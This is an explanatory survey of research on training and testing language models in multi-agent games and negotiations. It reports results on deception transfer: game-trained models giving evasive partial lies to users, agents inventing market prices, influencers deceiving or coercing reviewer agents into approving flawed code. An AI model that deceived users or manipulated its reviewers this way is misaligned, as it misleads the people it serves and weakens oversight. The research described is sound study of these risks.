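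Fairness is harder to assess, because an equal outcome can be a bad one. The GPT-4o-mini groups that emptied the lake got a perfect equality score, since every agent had taken the same 20 tons. Some measures of group success ignore how the resource is divided. In the shared-resource game in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), five players succeed if they take no more than 15 units in total. In GovSim, the fair division is obvious because all agents have the same role and rights. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives some agents more power than others, so they can no longer settle on a fair division by splitting everything equally.

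The language models looked weakest at punishment. Welfare Diplomacy's players failed to resist an obvious aggressor, and Concordia's agents struggled to discourage antisocial behaviour. In GovSim, excuses and punishment together made up only about 1% of what agents said. But the original GovSim game gives agents few ways to punish anyone, since they can only complain or fish more, which also hurts innocent agents.

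*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) gives five agents better tools for managing the fishery. They propose and vote on rules, and the program enforces the results. They can fine a member for catching too much, move resources between agents, or expel someone. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of groups that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the catch could not support all five agents even with restraint.

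## What language models carry over from games to other settings

A model that learns to mislead opponents in a game might become less honest as an assistant, or it might only have learned to play that game. Researchers cannot tell which from the game results alone. Transfer is the effect of training in one environment on behaviour in another, and several groups have looked for it by training language models on games and testing them elsewhere.

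### Hidden-role games

In a hidden-role game, a secret minority must avoid detection by the majority. In Werewolves, for example, two of six players are werewolves and know each other's roles. Each night, the werewolves choose a player to kill, and a villager called the Seer learns whether one player is a werewolf. Each day, the survivors speak in turn and vote to execute someone. The villagers win by eliminating both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they equal or outnumber the villagers.

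The game is zero-sum between the teams and fully cooperative within each team, but the villagers don't know who their teammates are. At the start, three of the other five players are on a villager's side. As in the prize game with mostly aligned senders, this gives villagers some reason to believe what they hear and gives werewolves a reason to lie. A reward for winning therefore encourages werewolves to deceive and villagers to detect deception.

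In hidden-role games, playing well for the majority and playing well for the hidden minority are different skills. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models on 22 games, six of them with hidden roles. In Resistance, spies try to sabotage missions without being caught. GPT-5-mini was the best model on the majority side, with a chess-style rating of 1296, but only average as a spy (1076). Qwen2.5-3B was also average as a spy (1050), but was the worst on the majority side (603).

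### Training on wins and losses

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, used three hidden-role games from this collection to train Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. The training had two stages:

1. **Imitation.** The model learned to reproduce the winning side's turns from 292 games won by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o or Gemma-3-27B.
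2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model played one seat, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B played the other team. Apart from a penalty for badly formatted moves, the reward depended only on who won.

In each round of reinforcement learning, the model played eight games from each of 36 starting positions. As in the Diplomacy training run, the algorithm compared games with the same starting position. If the model won two games and lost six, every turn in the wins received a score of about +1.7 and every turn in the losses about −0.6. If all eight games ended the same way, the algorithm could not use the results to rank them. Nobody graded individual statements, so a lie in a won game got the same credit as everything else the model said in that game.

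The table shows how often the model's team beat Gemma-3-27B:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Three training games | Three held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Untrained, with strategy guides by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After 180 rounds of reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| After 240 rounds | 85.6% | 44.7% |

Imitation helped the model a great deal in the games it trained on but barely helped in held-out games. Reinforcement learning at first improved its performance in both, but further training made it worse at the held-out games.

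The held-out result is less certain than it looks in the table. He et al. chose the 180-round version because it did best on the held-out games. When they repeated the training, the second model won only 38.1% of those games after 180 rounds, slightly less than after imitation alone. Ten runs with a version of the method that needs less compute averaged 45.8%, and all ten finished above the imitation-trained model.

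The held-out games also have hidden roles, so they test transfer only to similar games. In a tournament of 17 competitive games, the trained models improved mainly at hidden-role games. Two of the three model sizes also got better at bargaining. Results did not change significantly in matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in bluffing games, or in games about open alliances.

### Coordination and deception against a new opponent

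He and colleagues also tested the model against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not met in training. The next table combines all six games:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Majority side, against Gemma | Majority side, against Qwen3.8 | Hidden side, against Gemma | Hidden side, against Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.1% | 30.8% | 45.8% | 26.7% |
| After imitation | 44.4% | 40.8% | 51.9% | 37.5% |
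| After 180 rounds of reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 57.2% | 74.4% | 37.5% |

Reinforcement learning helped the model about equally against both opponents when it played on the majority side, but on the hidden side it improved by 22.5 percentage points against Gemma and not at all against Qwen3.8. The earlier gain from imitation carried over to Qwen3.8, so the model had learned something general about the deceiving role, but reinforcement learning seems to have added only ways of fooling Gemma.

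The majority side learned to combine its votes. In the training games, the share of its votes that went to a hidden player rose from 63% after imitation to 82%, and in the held-out games it rose from 47% to 64%. Seers more often announced what they had learned. All the villagers voted for a werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games of Werewolves, up from 15 after imitation.

Some of this coordination was crude. In one game, three villagers repeated most of the Seer's speech word for word. One of them, Shirley, referred to herself by name when she warned that others wanted to target her. Near-copies of earlier speeches rose from 19% to 43% of the model's speeches. Repeating an accusation helps when the first speaker is right, but it also spreads mistakes. In a held-out game, the hidden player copied a citizen's accusation, and the group voted out an innocent player.

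In these tests, the trained model also played every seat on its team. Its coordination transferred to new opponents, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would work with unfamiliar teammates. In Hanabi, agents that scored well with copies of themselves often failed when paired with unfamiliar teammates.

Training changed how the model deceived others when it played on the hidden side. Imitation raised the share of its speeches that accused a player it knew to be innocent from 17% to 22%. Reinforcement learning raised this share to 34% after 180 rounds and 40% after 240. Knowingly false statements of fact fell from 13% after imitation to 7%. Other players can often check a false claim about an earlier vote, but they cannot disprove an accusation such as "I find Robert suspicious".

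A player's role is not enough to identify its lies, because werewolves can tell the truth and villagers can make honest mistakes. There is no simple verbal sign of lying either. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared speeches by ordinary werewolves and ordinary villagers in 150 games between language models. The werewolves used more words expressing certainty and more words expressing uncertainty than the villagers did.

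He and colleagues dealt with this by giving Claude Sonnet 5.5 all the players' private information, so it could tell a knowingly false accusation from a mistaken one. They checked 16 of its framing and white-lie labels by hand and agreed with all of them. The check was small, but it makes labelling mistakes a less likely explanation for the rise in framing.

### Honesty in conversations with users

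The most important test took the model out of games altogether. AI-LieDar is a set of simulated conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a fault in a product it is selling. He and colleagues ran 290 of these conversations with each version of Qwen3-4B:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
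| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 rounds of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 rounds | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

A partial lie is an answer that conceals the problem or is evasive. Imitation training increased the number of conversations in which the model was truthful from 45 to 76. When asked about one product, the model without this training said it could "confidently say there are no known issues", while the imitation-trained model mentioned a faulty zipper.

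Reinforcement learning then replaced outright falsehoods with partial lies, but the share of truthful answers did not change significantly. A test that counted only outright falsehoods would show the model becoming more honest at every stage, including this one.

The change resembles the one in the games, where the model moved from checkable falsehoods to accusations that nobody could disprove. It is the study's best evidence that reinforcement learning on games changed a disposition, since the assistant could have told the truth in every conversation. It suggests that the training changed how the model deceived people more than how often.

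Some vague answers might reflect a damaged model rather than deliberate concealment, because the largest change appears after 240 rounds, when the model had already become worse at unfamiliar games and sometimes produced nonsense. GPT-6-Luna also both played the user and judged the answers, so the results depend on how it distinguishes an incomplete answer from a partial lie.

The effect of imitation is even harder to attribute to games. The examples came from stronger models, and Qwen may have picked up their general way of writing, since its answers became about half as long after training. Training another copy of Qwen on those models' writing about unrelated subjects would help to separate the effect of their writing style from any effect of the games.

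Models can also evade more often than they lie without any game training. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports on 1,100 games of Among Us, another hidden-role game, played by agents based on Llama 3.2. The agents mostly deceived with vague or hedged statements and rarely told outright lies. Their deception increased under social pressure but did not reliably help them win. A game-trained model's evasiveness is therefore evidence of transfer only if the model is more evasive than it was before training.

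### Why winning can be a poor teacher

The reward that worked for He's team can also fail. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) trained one player at a time in six hidden-role games, rewarding wins with 1 and losses with 0. In Werewolf, the average reward reached about 0.88 during training but ended near 0.38. In One Night Werewolf, it ended about where it started. The best result was in Secret Hitler, where elections and policies give players clearer evidence of who is on which side.

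A win or loss depends on too many things to show which choices were good. Suppose a villager correctly identifies a werewolf, but nobody listens and the villagers lose. Training then discourages the correct accusation. If the villager accuses an innocent player but the werewolves make a mistake and lose, training encourages the false accusation. These errors should average out over enough games, but training may become unstable first.

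In the game Avalon, the Assassin role has a clearer link between inference and reward. If the evil side is about to lose, its Assassin can still win by identifying Merlin, a player on the good side with secret information, so much of the Assassin's reward depends on a single inference. Of the four roles that Zhang and colleagues trained separately, only the Assassin showed clear and lasting improvement. It also learned to say very little before making its choice.

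The researchers then rewarded specific skills. Rewarding models for working out which side each player was on raised one model's accuracy in Avalon from about 55% to 78%. In One Night Werewolf, the researchers trained models to play the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf wins. They rewarded these models for getting other players to vote for an innocent player. DeepSeek-7B's success rate rose by 28.7 percentage points, while four other models improved by 2 to 12 points.

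The second reward trains manipulation directly, whereas a reward for winning also reinforces honest play in the majority role. But a similar reward for influence can train honest persuasion when the model plays on the good side. Zhang and colleagues combined rewards for reading other players and for influencing them, and trained a model to play every villager in nine-player Werewolf. The villagers' win rate rose from about 10% to over 95%, and the model later won 72% to 96% of its games against nine different opponents.

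He's team may have had more success with wins and losses because the imitation stage had already raised the model's win rate from 33% to 57%. They also trained on three games together and replayed each starting position eight times. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered most. Zhang's team studied only hidden-role games, so their results do not show whether a model trained to redirect votes would be more manipulative as an assistant.

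### Transfer between similar negotiations

Transfer also depends on how similar the two situations are. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, presented a training method called SocialRL. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B in six kinds of negotiation and tested each copy in all six. Every copy learned from its own side's result. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table shows four of the six settings:

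| Trained on | Craigslist prices | Marketplace prices | Job contracts | Meeting times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negotiation | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Craigslist prices | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Marketplace prices | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Job contracts | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Meeting times | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

Gains carried over most between the two price negotiations. Training the model to negotiate meeting times improved its scheduling but made it much worse at negotiating Craigslist sales and job contracts. Training that improves a model at one kind of negotiation can therefore make it worse at another.

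Most of the largest gain seems to come from imitation. The model trained on Craigslist first learned to imitate example negotiations, then went through reinforcement learning. It scored 0.17 on Marketplace before either stage, 0.44 after imitation, and 0.49 after reinforcement learning. The Marketplace model also began with imitation, so we can't tell from the table how much reinforcement learning alone would transfer.

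The models also learned to protect private information. The share of the buyer's messages on Craigslist that mentioned the price it hoped to pay fell from 53% before training to 1% after imitation. Keeping a target price private isn't deceptive, but the buyer also began to support its offers more often by mentioning what similar items cost, in 30% of messages, up from 4%. The model had no market information, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that it invented some of these references.

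Reinforcement learning then made the buyer concede more slowly and use more phrases such as "final offer". The bluffing about market prices had already appeared during imitation, before the model was rewarded for getting a good deal. Imitation can't explain why models in the earlier bargaining experiments became less honest as they learned to earn more, if those experiments used reward training alone.

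Hua and colleagues measured how well the models negotiated in each new setting, but not whether they still invented prices. A copy trained on Craigslist may do well on Marketplace because it opens with a low offer, without being any more willing to lie.

Self-play experiments also provide little evidence about whether a model would choose to cooperate or deceive. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models on two-player zero-sum games such as Kuhn Poker, a very small version of poker, and *MARSHAL* (2025) used both cooperative and competitive games. According to He and colleagues, both kinds of training improved the models' reasoning, and *MARSHAL* also improved their play in unfamiliar games. However, better reasoning can help a model either cooperate or deceive.

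Self-play was less successful in hidden-role games. In He et al.'s experiments, a single model that learned both sides won 42.8% of held-out games after 40 rounds, but training collapsed around round 90 as the model began to write endlessly long messages. Training only one player against a fixed opponent was more stable.

### Training to win an audience

Competition can also reward deception when the agents never speak to each other. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the more popular message. In a second version of the method, it also learned to predict what the audience had thought of both messages.

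GPT-4o then checked new messages for harmful content, such as claims that the product description didn't support. The next table gives the share of messages it flagged before training and after the second method:

| Type of message and problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
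| Social media, disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's summary describes these changes in relative terms, which makes some of them sound larger than they are. Its "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches among 1,024 products. Qwen's 188.6% increase in social media disinformation is more substantial, rising from about 17 posts to 49.

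Winning did not always require more deception. Llama's posts became more popular with the simulated audience while containing less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became slightly more misleading but barely more successful. The training itself may therefore have caused some of the change, regardless of what the audience preferred. A control group trained on randomly chosen messages instead of popular ones would show how much.

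In one case, the audience's preferences carried over to people, who chose the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. However, El and Zou looked for deception only in the kinds of messages the models had been trained to write. Their results show that competing for an audience can reward deception, but not that a model trained to sell products would be less honest in other settings.

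### Moral rewards in small games

Researchers can also use games to train cooperation by adding a moral principle to the reward. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) tried this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with two kinds of reward, one based on the agent's actions and the other on their consequences.

A reward based on consequences can count both players' payoffs. With the payoffs used earlier, joint cooperation totals 2, one-sided defection 1, and joint defection 0. Cooperating therefore adds 1 to the total whatever the other player does, so an agent rewarded for the total no longer faces a dilemma. A reward based on actions could instead penalise an agent for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated.

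Tennant and colleagues found that this training could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy. Some of the moral strategies also carried over to other matrix games. But these games are very similar to the training game, and an agent that has learned to choose the cooperative move may not recognise the equivalent choice in a conversation.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) applied a related idea to GPT-4o through imitation instead of reward. The researchers generated examples of a selfish player and a moral player in a Prisoner's Dilemma with moves in sequence. The moral player comes from an economic model called *homo moralis*, which values a move partly by its own payoff and partly by what would happen if everyone did the same:

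value of a move = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × payoff if both players made that move.

The weight κ runs from 0, for a selfish player, to just below 1. In the simultaneous game described earlier, defecting earns a player half a point more than cooperating. But if both players make the same move, cooperating earns 1 and defecting earns 0. The moral player therefore cooperates if κ is greater than ⅓. Setting κ gives researchers a precise way to create agents with different dispositions in the same game.

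*Pedagogical Games* tested whether moral rewards affect a model's behavior in settings less like the training games. The researchers trained a model only on games described in numbers, with no moral language, and then tested it in unrelated interactive environments, where it took up to 35% fewer harmful actions. But the effect appeared only if training included repeated public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone.

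This is more direct evidence of a useful disposition than better play in another matrix game would be. It also suggests that the choice of training game matters even when the reward has a moral component. However, 35% is the largest reduction, so the usual effect may be much smaller. Fewer harmful actions could also have different causes, such as greater concern for others or a general reluctance to act.

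### Comparing cooperative and competitive training

Researchers could test whether competitive games make models less honest by training copies of one model on the same game with different scoring. In the book-and-hats game, one copy could learn from its own points and another from the product of both players' points. A third could do the same amount of training on a task with no other player. All three would take the same honesty test outside the game. Any difference between the first two would come from the scoring, while the third would show the effect of additional training in general.

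The studies of hidden-role games, negotiation and audiences do not make this comparison. He and colleagues trained one model in both roles, so their results do not show whether its evasive answers to users came from playing werewolves, playing villagers or reinforcement learning in general. Training a separate copy for each role would help distinguish these causes. Hua and colleagues compared negotiations but always rewarded the model for its own side's result, and El and Zou did not test a version in which the writers shared a goal.

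The experiments with moral rewards are closer, because they change what the agent values but keep the same kind of game. *Pedagogical Games* also compares training games with each other. The earlier curriculum experiment is another partial comparison. Games that favoured defection could leave its agents pessimistic about cooperation, but the experiment did not measure honesty towards users.

Most of the models in these experiments are also small. He et al. found that 1.7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 learned the games about as well as the 4-billion version, but their figures for conversations with users come from the 4-billion model. Before training, that model told outright falsehoods in 62% of those conversations, so it had a lot of room to improve. A model that rarely lies to users before training might change less, or in the other direction.

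## Whether benchmark choice pushes research toward manipulation

A game can influence AI development even if no model carries bad habits out of it. If researchers compete for high scores in a game that rewards deception, they may produce better methods for deceiving, which others can then use elsewhere. The argument has four steps:

1. A benchmark's score defines success.
2. Researchers develop methods that raise the score.
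3. Other people reuse the methods and the environment, including to train new models.
4. If deception raises the score, the field gets better at building agents that deceive.

There is good evidence that people reuse environments, but much less that this has produced better deceivers.

### Which games researchers study

In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues analysed citations to examine the field's choice of games. They used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort papers into those about common interests, mixed motives and pure conflict. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, about 10% to 15% of citations to multi-agent papers were to papers on pure conflict. The figure was 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

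Machine-learning researchers therefore paid unusual attention to games like chess, Go and poker. Benchmarks may not have caused the imbalance, since researchers may also have chosen two-player zero-sum games because they are mathematically convenient. The keywords were only a rough guide to what each paper studied, and the analysis is six years old.

Whether a game is purely competitive is also a poor guide to how much manipulation it rewards. Poker and chess are both purely competitive, but poker rewards bluffing, while chess gives players nothing to lie about. In the prize game, lying benefited senders only when they and the receivers usually shared an interest. Dafoe and colleagues recommend more research on mixed-motive games, but that shift could lead benchmarks to reward more deception.

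They also saw researchers turning to fully cooperative games such as Hanabi and Overcooked. Three years later, Mukobi and colleagues wrote that most multi-agent benchmarks were either zero-sum or purely cooperative. At that point, the field was studying both conflict and cooperation but neglecting mixed-motive games.

Methods developed for one type of game can be used in another. Researchers developed counterfactual regret minimisation for poker. It improves a strategy by tracking how much better each alternative choice would have done. According to Dafoe and colleagues, others later used it to improve algorithms for mixed-motive games. Reusing a method therefore doesn't have to spread the behaviour that its original benchmark rewarded.

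### What a leaderboard counts

A benchmark can favour rivalry through its scoring as well as its choice of games. Four of SocialGym's 22 games test cooperation and coordination, but the overall rating counts only the other 18. Hidden-role games supply 43% of the matches behind that rating, but their extra weight has little effect on the ranking. When He and colleagues weighted all five families of games equally, the new ranking correlated at 0.96 with the original.

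The way the rating treats each match may matter more. It counts only who scored higher, which makes bargaining, a mixed-motive game, zero-sum. Suppose two models have to divide 100 tokens and get nothing if they fail to agree. A 60–40 split counts as a win for one and a loss for the other, while no deal counts as a tie, worth half a win to each. The model offered 40 tokens would therefore get a better rating by refusing, although both models would end up with none.

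He et al. found that GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of bargaining offers that gave it less than half the tokens, and they treat this as a strategic weakness. It is a weakness by the standard of the tournament's rating, but accepting could make sense for a model whose goal was to get as many tokens as possible. The models in the tournament did not learn from the rating, so it could affect model behaviour only if developers later used it to select or train models.

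### From testing to training

He and colleagues introduced SocialGym in August 2026 and suggested that its results could eventually serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. By November, they had trained models on three of its games. They chose hidden-role games partly because these separated models best on the leaderboard. They also used the leaderboard to choose the models whose winning games Qwen would imitate.

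The Diplomacy harness also became a training environment. In August 2025, Duffy and colleagues presented it as an evaluation tool that researchers with small budgets could afford, since a full game with a small model cost about $1. Two months later, the media and software company Every announced that it was spinning out Good Start Labs, run by Alex Duffy, to produce reinforcement learning data for leading AI developers.

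Every's chief executive, Dan Shipper, wrote in *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* (2025) that the project asks models to "lie, cheat, and betray each other to win the game". He considered this behaviour an ideal source of training data on alignment and deception. Developers could use such data to train a lie detector or to make a model better at lying.

In February 2026, Duffy reported in *We Trained an AI on a Board Game* that training Qwen3-235B on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy had improved its performance in other games, including Hanabi, by more than 10%. The model also did better on tests of customer support and industrial maintenance. Duffy wrote that Arcee, a US developer of open models, was using the environment to train its Trinity models. These claims come from the company that supplies the environment, and the article gives no results for honesty.

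Evaluation environments can therefore become training environments within months. Some researchers plan for both uses from the start, as Zhang and colleagues did with their arena of hidden-role games.

It is less clear that this training produces better deceivers. Reinforcement learning improved He and colleagues' model on the hidden side only against the opponent it had trained with. They list this as a limitation and suggest that the model may need more varied opponents to learn "transferable deceptive strategies". This fits the argument that benchmarks push research toward manipulation, since researchers will want to improve a player that can't fool new opponents. He and colleagues also advise anyone using such training outside research to monitor how deception changes, both in games and elsewhere.

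Developers may also choose these games for reasons unrelated to deception. Duffy attributes his model's gains to skills such as tracking context and coping with shifting priorities. A developer who wants those skills for a customer support agent may not check whether training also made the agent more deceptive. Good Start Labs planned to include a leaderboard of how often models betray their allies, which could help if developers treated a high betrayal rate as a warning rather than a goal.

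### Military interest in Diplomacy

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, has also funded Diplomacy research with an explicit interest in deception. Its SHADE programme used an environment based on the game and invited proposals for negotiating agents that would improve "strategic decision-making, collaboration, and deception" (DARPA, 2021).

The notice is unclear about whether the agency wanted agents to deceive or to recognise deception. *ALLAN*, a University of Maryland page about its SHADE project, emphasises recognising deception, because diplomats have to deal with untrustworthy allies and adversaries. HigherGov, a website that tracks US government contracts, lists one support contract, with a potential value of about $1.6 million. SHADE is evidence that a military agency saw Diplomacy as a way to study deception, but not that the project produced deceptive systems.

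Research that avoids games with deception could still be put to military use. DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, a programme with proposals due in August 2026, seeks groups of AI agents that can coordinate on long missions in contested environments. Agents in such a group share a goal, as players do in Hanabi and Overcooked, so methods from those games could be useful for the programme.

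### Skills that serve both cooperation and coercion

The same problem arises with individual skills. Dafoe and colleagues define coercion as getting something from another party through threats or force, and point out that it draws on many of the same capabilities as cooperation.

Suppose a supplier's agent learns that a buyer's factory will run out of parts on Friday. It could offer an earlier delivery that benefits both companies, or threaten to withhold the parts unless the buyer pays double. Either way, it has to understand the buyer's situation, communicate convincingly, and make the buyer believe it will do what it says. A benchmark that improves these skills therefore makes the agent better at both kinds of negotiation. Knowing how to design institutions can also help someone enforce obedience or bend existing rules to serve a small group.

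*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents a method for training agents to choose actions partly for their effect on what observers believe. A robot could use it to make its intentions clear to a human teammate, but according to the paper, the same mechanism could also train agents to deceive people. So far, the method works only in games with a fixed structure and a known set of roles, not in open conversation.

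This risk remains even when researchers have good intentions. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that safeguards should depend on what research makes possible rather than on why researchers do it. Its example is a game character that lies so that players can practise spotting lies. Someone else could use the same mechanism to manipulate people outside the game.

The paper also distinguishes persuasion from deception by whether the agent acts as though its claim were true. If the supplier's agent says that parts are scarce, it is persuading if it plans its own deliveries around the shortage and deceiving if it plans them around a full warehouse. A benchmark that records only whether the buyer agreed rewards both equally.

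The Cooperative AI Foundation responds to the dual-use problem with a policy of differential progress. It wants to fund research that advances cooperative capabilities faster than capabilities that are also useful for deceiving, manipulating or disempowering others. It defines cooperative capabilities as those that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments. Mukobi and colleagues applied the same principle to a single game when they designed Welfare Diplomacy.

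The policy requires predicting which skills favour cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that skill at cheap talk may do so, because listeners can ignore messages that don't benefit them. This holds in the prize game if the receiver knows how many senders are aligned. But a receiver who assumes that 80% are aligned when only 20% are will believe the messages and be right only 20% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A better talker can therefore leave listeners worse off than if they had never listened, if it leads them to overestimate its goodwill.

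Dafoe and colleagues also suggest that agreements binding several parties may favour cooperation more than commitments that one party makes alone. For example, the locked steering wheel in Chicken helps only one driver, while a binding contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma helps both players. However, companies could use the same kind of contract to fix prices, so an agreement's effects on people outside it matter too.

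### Measuring manipulation without training it

One reply to the argument is that people can't defend against deception without measuring it. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how to measure it without training a model to deceive. The researchers instructed existing models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to influence another agent by persuasion, deception or coercion.

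In three of the five environments, the influencer asked a reviewing agent to approve something it should have rejected: a plan that conflicted with a privacy policy, code with a security flaw, or a research report that departed from its registered methods. In the fourth, two assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users. For coercion, the influencer also had tools to penalize the other agent or put a named person at risk of harm.

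The table shows the average effect of each instruction. Without an instruction to influence the reviewer or negotiate unfairly, approvals were rare and the influencer got its preferred meeting time in only 2.7% of runs.

| Instruction | Increase in approvals (percentage points) | Influencer's preferred meeting time | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 18.9 | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 31.2 | 69.7% | 13.4% |
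| Coerce | 5.7 | 53.5% | 44.7% |

In the fifth environment, where two agents worked on a research problem and shared a forum, Smith and colleagues tested only persuasion. An influencer that secretly aimed to redirect its colleague's research raised by 21.4 percentage points the share of runs in which the colleague changed direction.

The approval figures somewhat exaggerate the effect of influence because influencers could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended with the reviewer's first decision. The persuasion results also include deception. Smith and colleagues told these influencers not to invent anything, but 57% of their conversations with reviewers contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% without an instruction to influence. Coercion may look weaker partly because some models refused to try it, most often Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused in 95% of its review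 runs.

When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time and usually said that it had no bearing on their decision. They were much worse at handling false information. In the code reviews, some repeated the influencer's claims about how the software would run as if they were facts, although the influencer could not have known whether they were true. Checking such claims independently would probably help defenders more than training reviewers to resist pressure.

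The study measures how well models can manipulate when told to, not whether they would choose to. It also shows little about how much they might improve with training. Still, it meets the need for a way to measure deception without directly making models better at it.

The need to measure deception is a weaker reason to train models on it than to test them on it. Researchers building a lie detector may want to test it on a model trained to deceive, but they can often train the detector alone. Zhang and colleagues designed their arena to separate reading other players from influencing them, so researchers can reward a model for working out who is on which side without rewarding it for misleading anyone. A model could still use that skill to manipulate people, but the training gives it no direct practice in doing so.

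A decision not to train on a benchmark does not bind other developers. Smith and colleagues published their code and data, and each review ends in a clear approval or rejection that another developer could use as a reward. SocialGym shows how quickly this can happen.

### Competition as a teacher

Dafoe and colleagues also object that competition may be a valuable way to teach cooperation. When one group improves, its competitor faces a harder problem, so the difficulty rises as the players learn. They point to evolution, in which competition between groups plausibly drove major advances in cooperation within them.

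Experiments by He and colleagues give this some support, since playing against a hidden enemy taught the majority side to coordinate. But the same reward encouraged false accusations when the model played on the hidden side. Training only the majority side would avoid giving the model direct practice in the hidden role, though it would still need deceptive opponents.

Agents can also get increasingly useful practice without competition. Jha and colleagues' agents learned to work with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked by training in a stream of different kitchens. Varied tasks may be enough to teach skills such as dividing work and staying out of a partner's way, but they would not teach an agent to protect itself from exploitation.

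Some coercion also helps to maintain cooperation. People can rely on a contract partly because breaking it brings a penalty, and the punishing agents in Kramár's Diplomacy experiments made betrayal rare. If researchers avoided every skill that could be used to coerce, they might build agents as defenceless as the GPT-4 players in Welfare Diplomacy. This is a reason to teach agents to punish broken agreements, but not to reward them for threatening others whenever that gives them an advantage.

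### Whether gains in coercion cancel out

Even if research improves both cooperation and coercion, the overall effect could still be good. Dafoe and colleagues' Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial holds that large, widely shared improvements in cooperative skill tend to raise overall welfare, even after counting harm to outsiders and any accompanying gains in coercion.

Their first argument is that cooperation by definition benefits the people who cooperate, while harm to others is a secondary effect. They expect the direct benefits to often outweigh the harm if many people gain the skill to cooperate. This is plausible but not guaranteed, since a few companies that fix prices can take money from millions of customers.

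Their second argument is that gains in coercion tend to cancel out. Two chess players who take the same lessons don't gain much advantage over each other, whereas two negotiators who get better at finding good deals both benefit. Dafoe and colleagues say the argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth, though they think deterrence can also cancel out gains in destructive power, as with nuclear weapons.

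The prize game shows when this works for deception. Suppose two agents take turns as sender and receiver, and their interests match in 80% of rounds. Each averages 0.9 points a round whether both always tell the truth or both learn to lie whenever their interests conflict, because an agent gains from lying as a sender what it loses from being lied to as a receiver.

Now suppose their interests match in only 40% of rounds. Truthful agents would average 0.7. Once both learn to lie, neither can trust the other's messages, and each averages 0.5. Equal gains in deception therefore cancel out only while messages remain worth believing. After that, both agents lose the benefits of communication.

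Coercion can also destroy value instead of transferring it. In Smith and colleagues' scheduling task, almost 45% of the negotiations with a coercive agent ended without a meeting, which was worse for both users. The time limit may have caused some of these failures, because it was shorter than in the other negotiations.

Dafoe and colleagues' third argument is that history suggests broad cooperation tends to outperform smaller parasitic or rivalrous groups, since cells combined into organisms, and tribes into cities and states. But this record is better evidence of which groups grew than of how outsiders fared, and states that cooperate well internally can also fight larger wars.

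The hypothesis also depends on improvements being widely shared, and improvements from benchmarks may not be. A company can train its negotiating agent on thousands of games, while its customers have only their ordinary experience or a weaker assistant. Better deception by the company's agent would then shift money from the customers to the company, because the customers would have no similar improvement to offset it.

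## Criteria for choosing an environment

An agent's behaviour in a game is useful to a developer only if it predicts behaviour in other situations. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that toy experiments with current language models are not robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world.

### Why games may say little about dispositions

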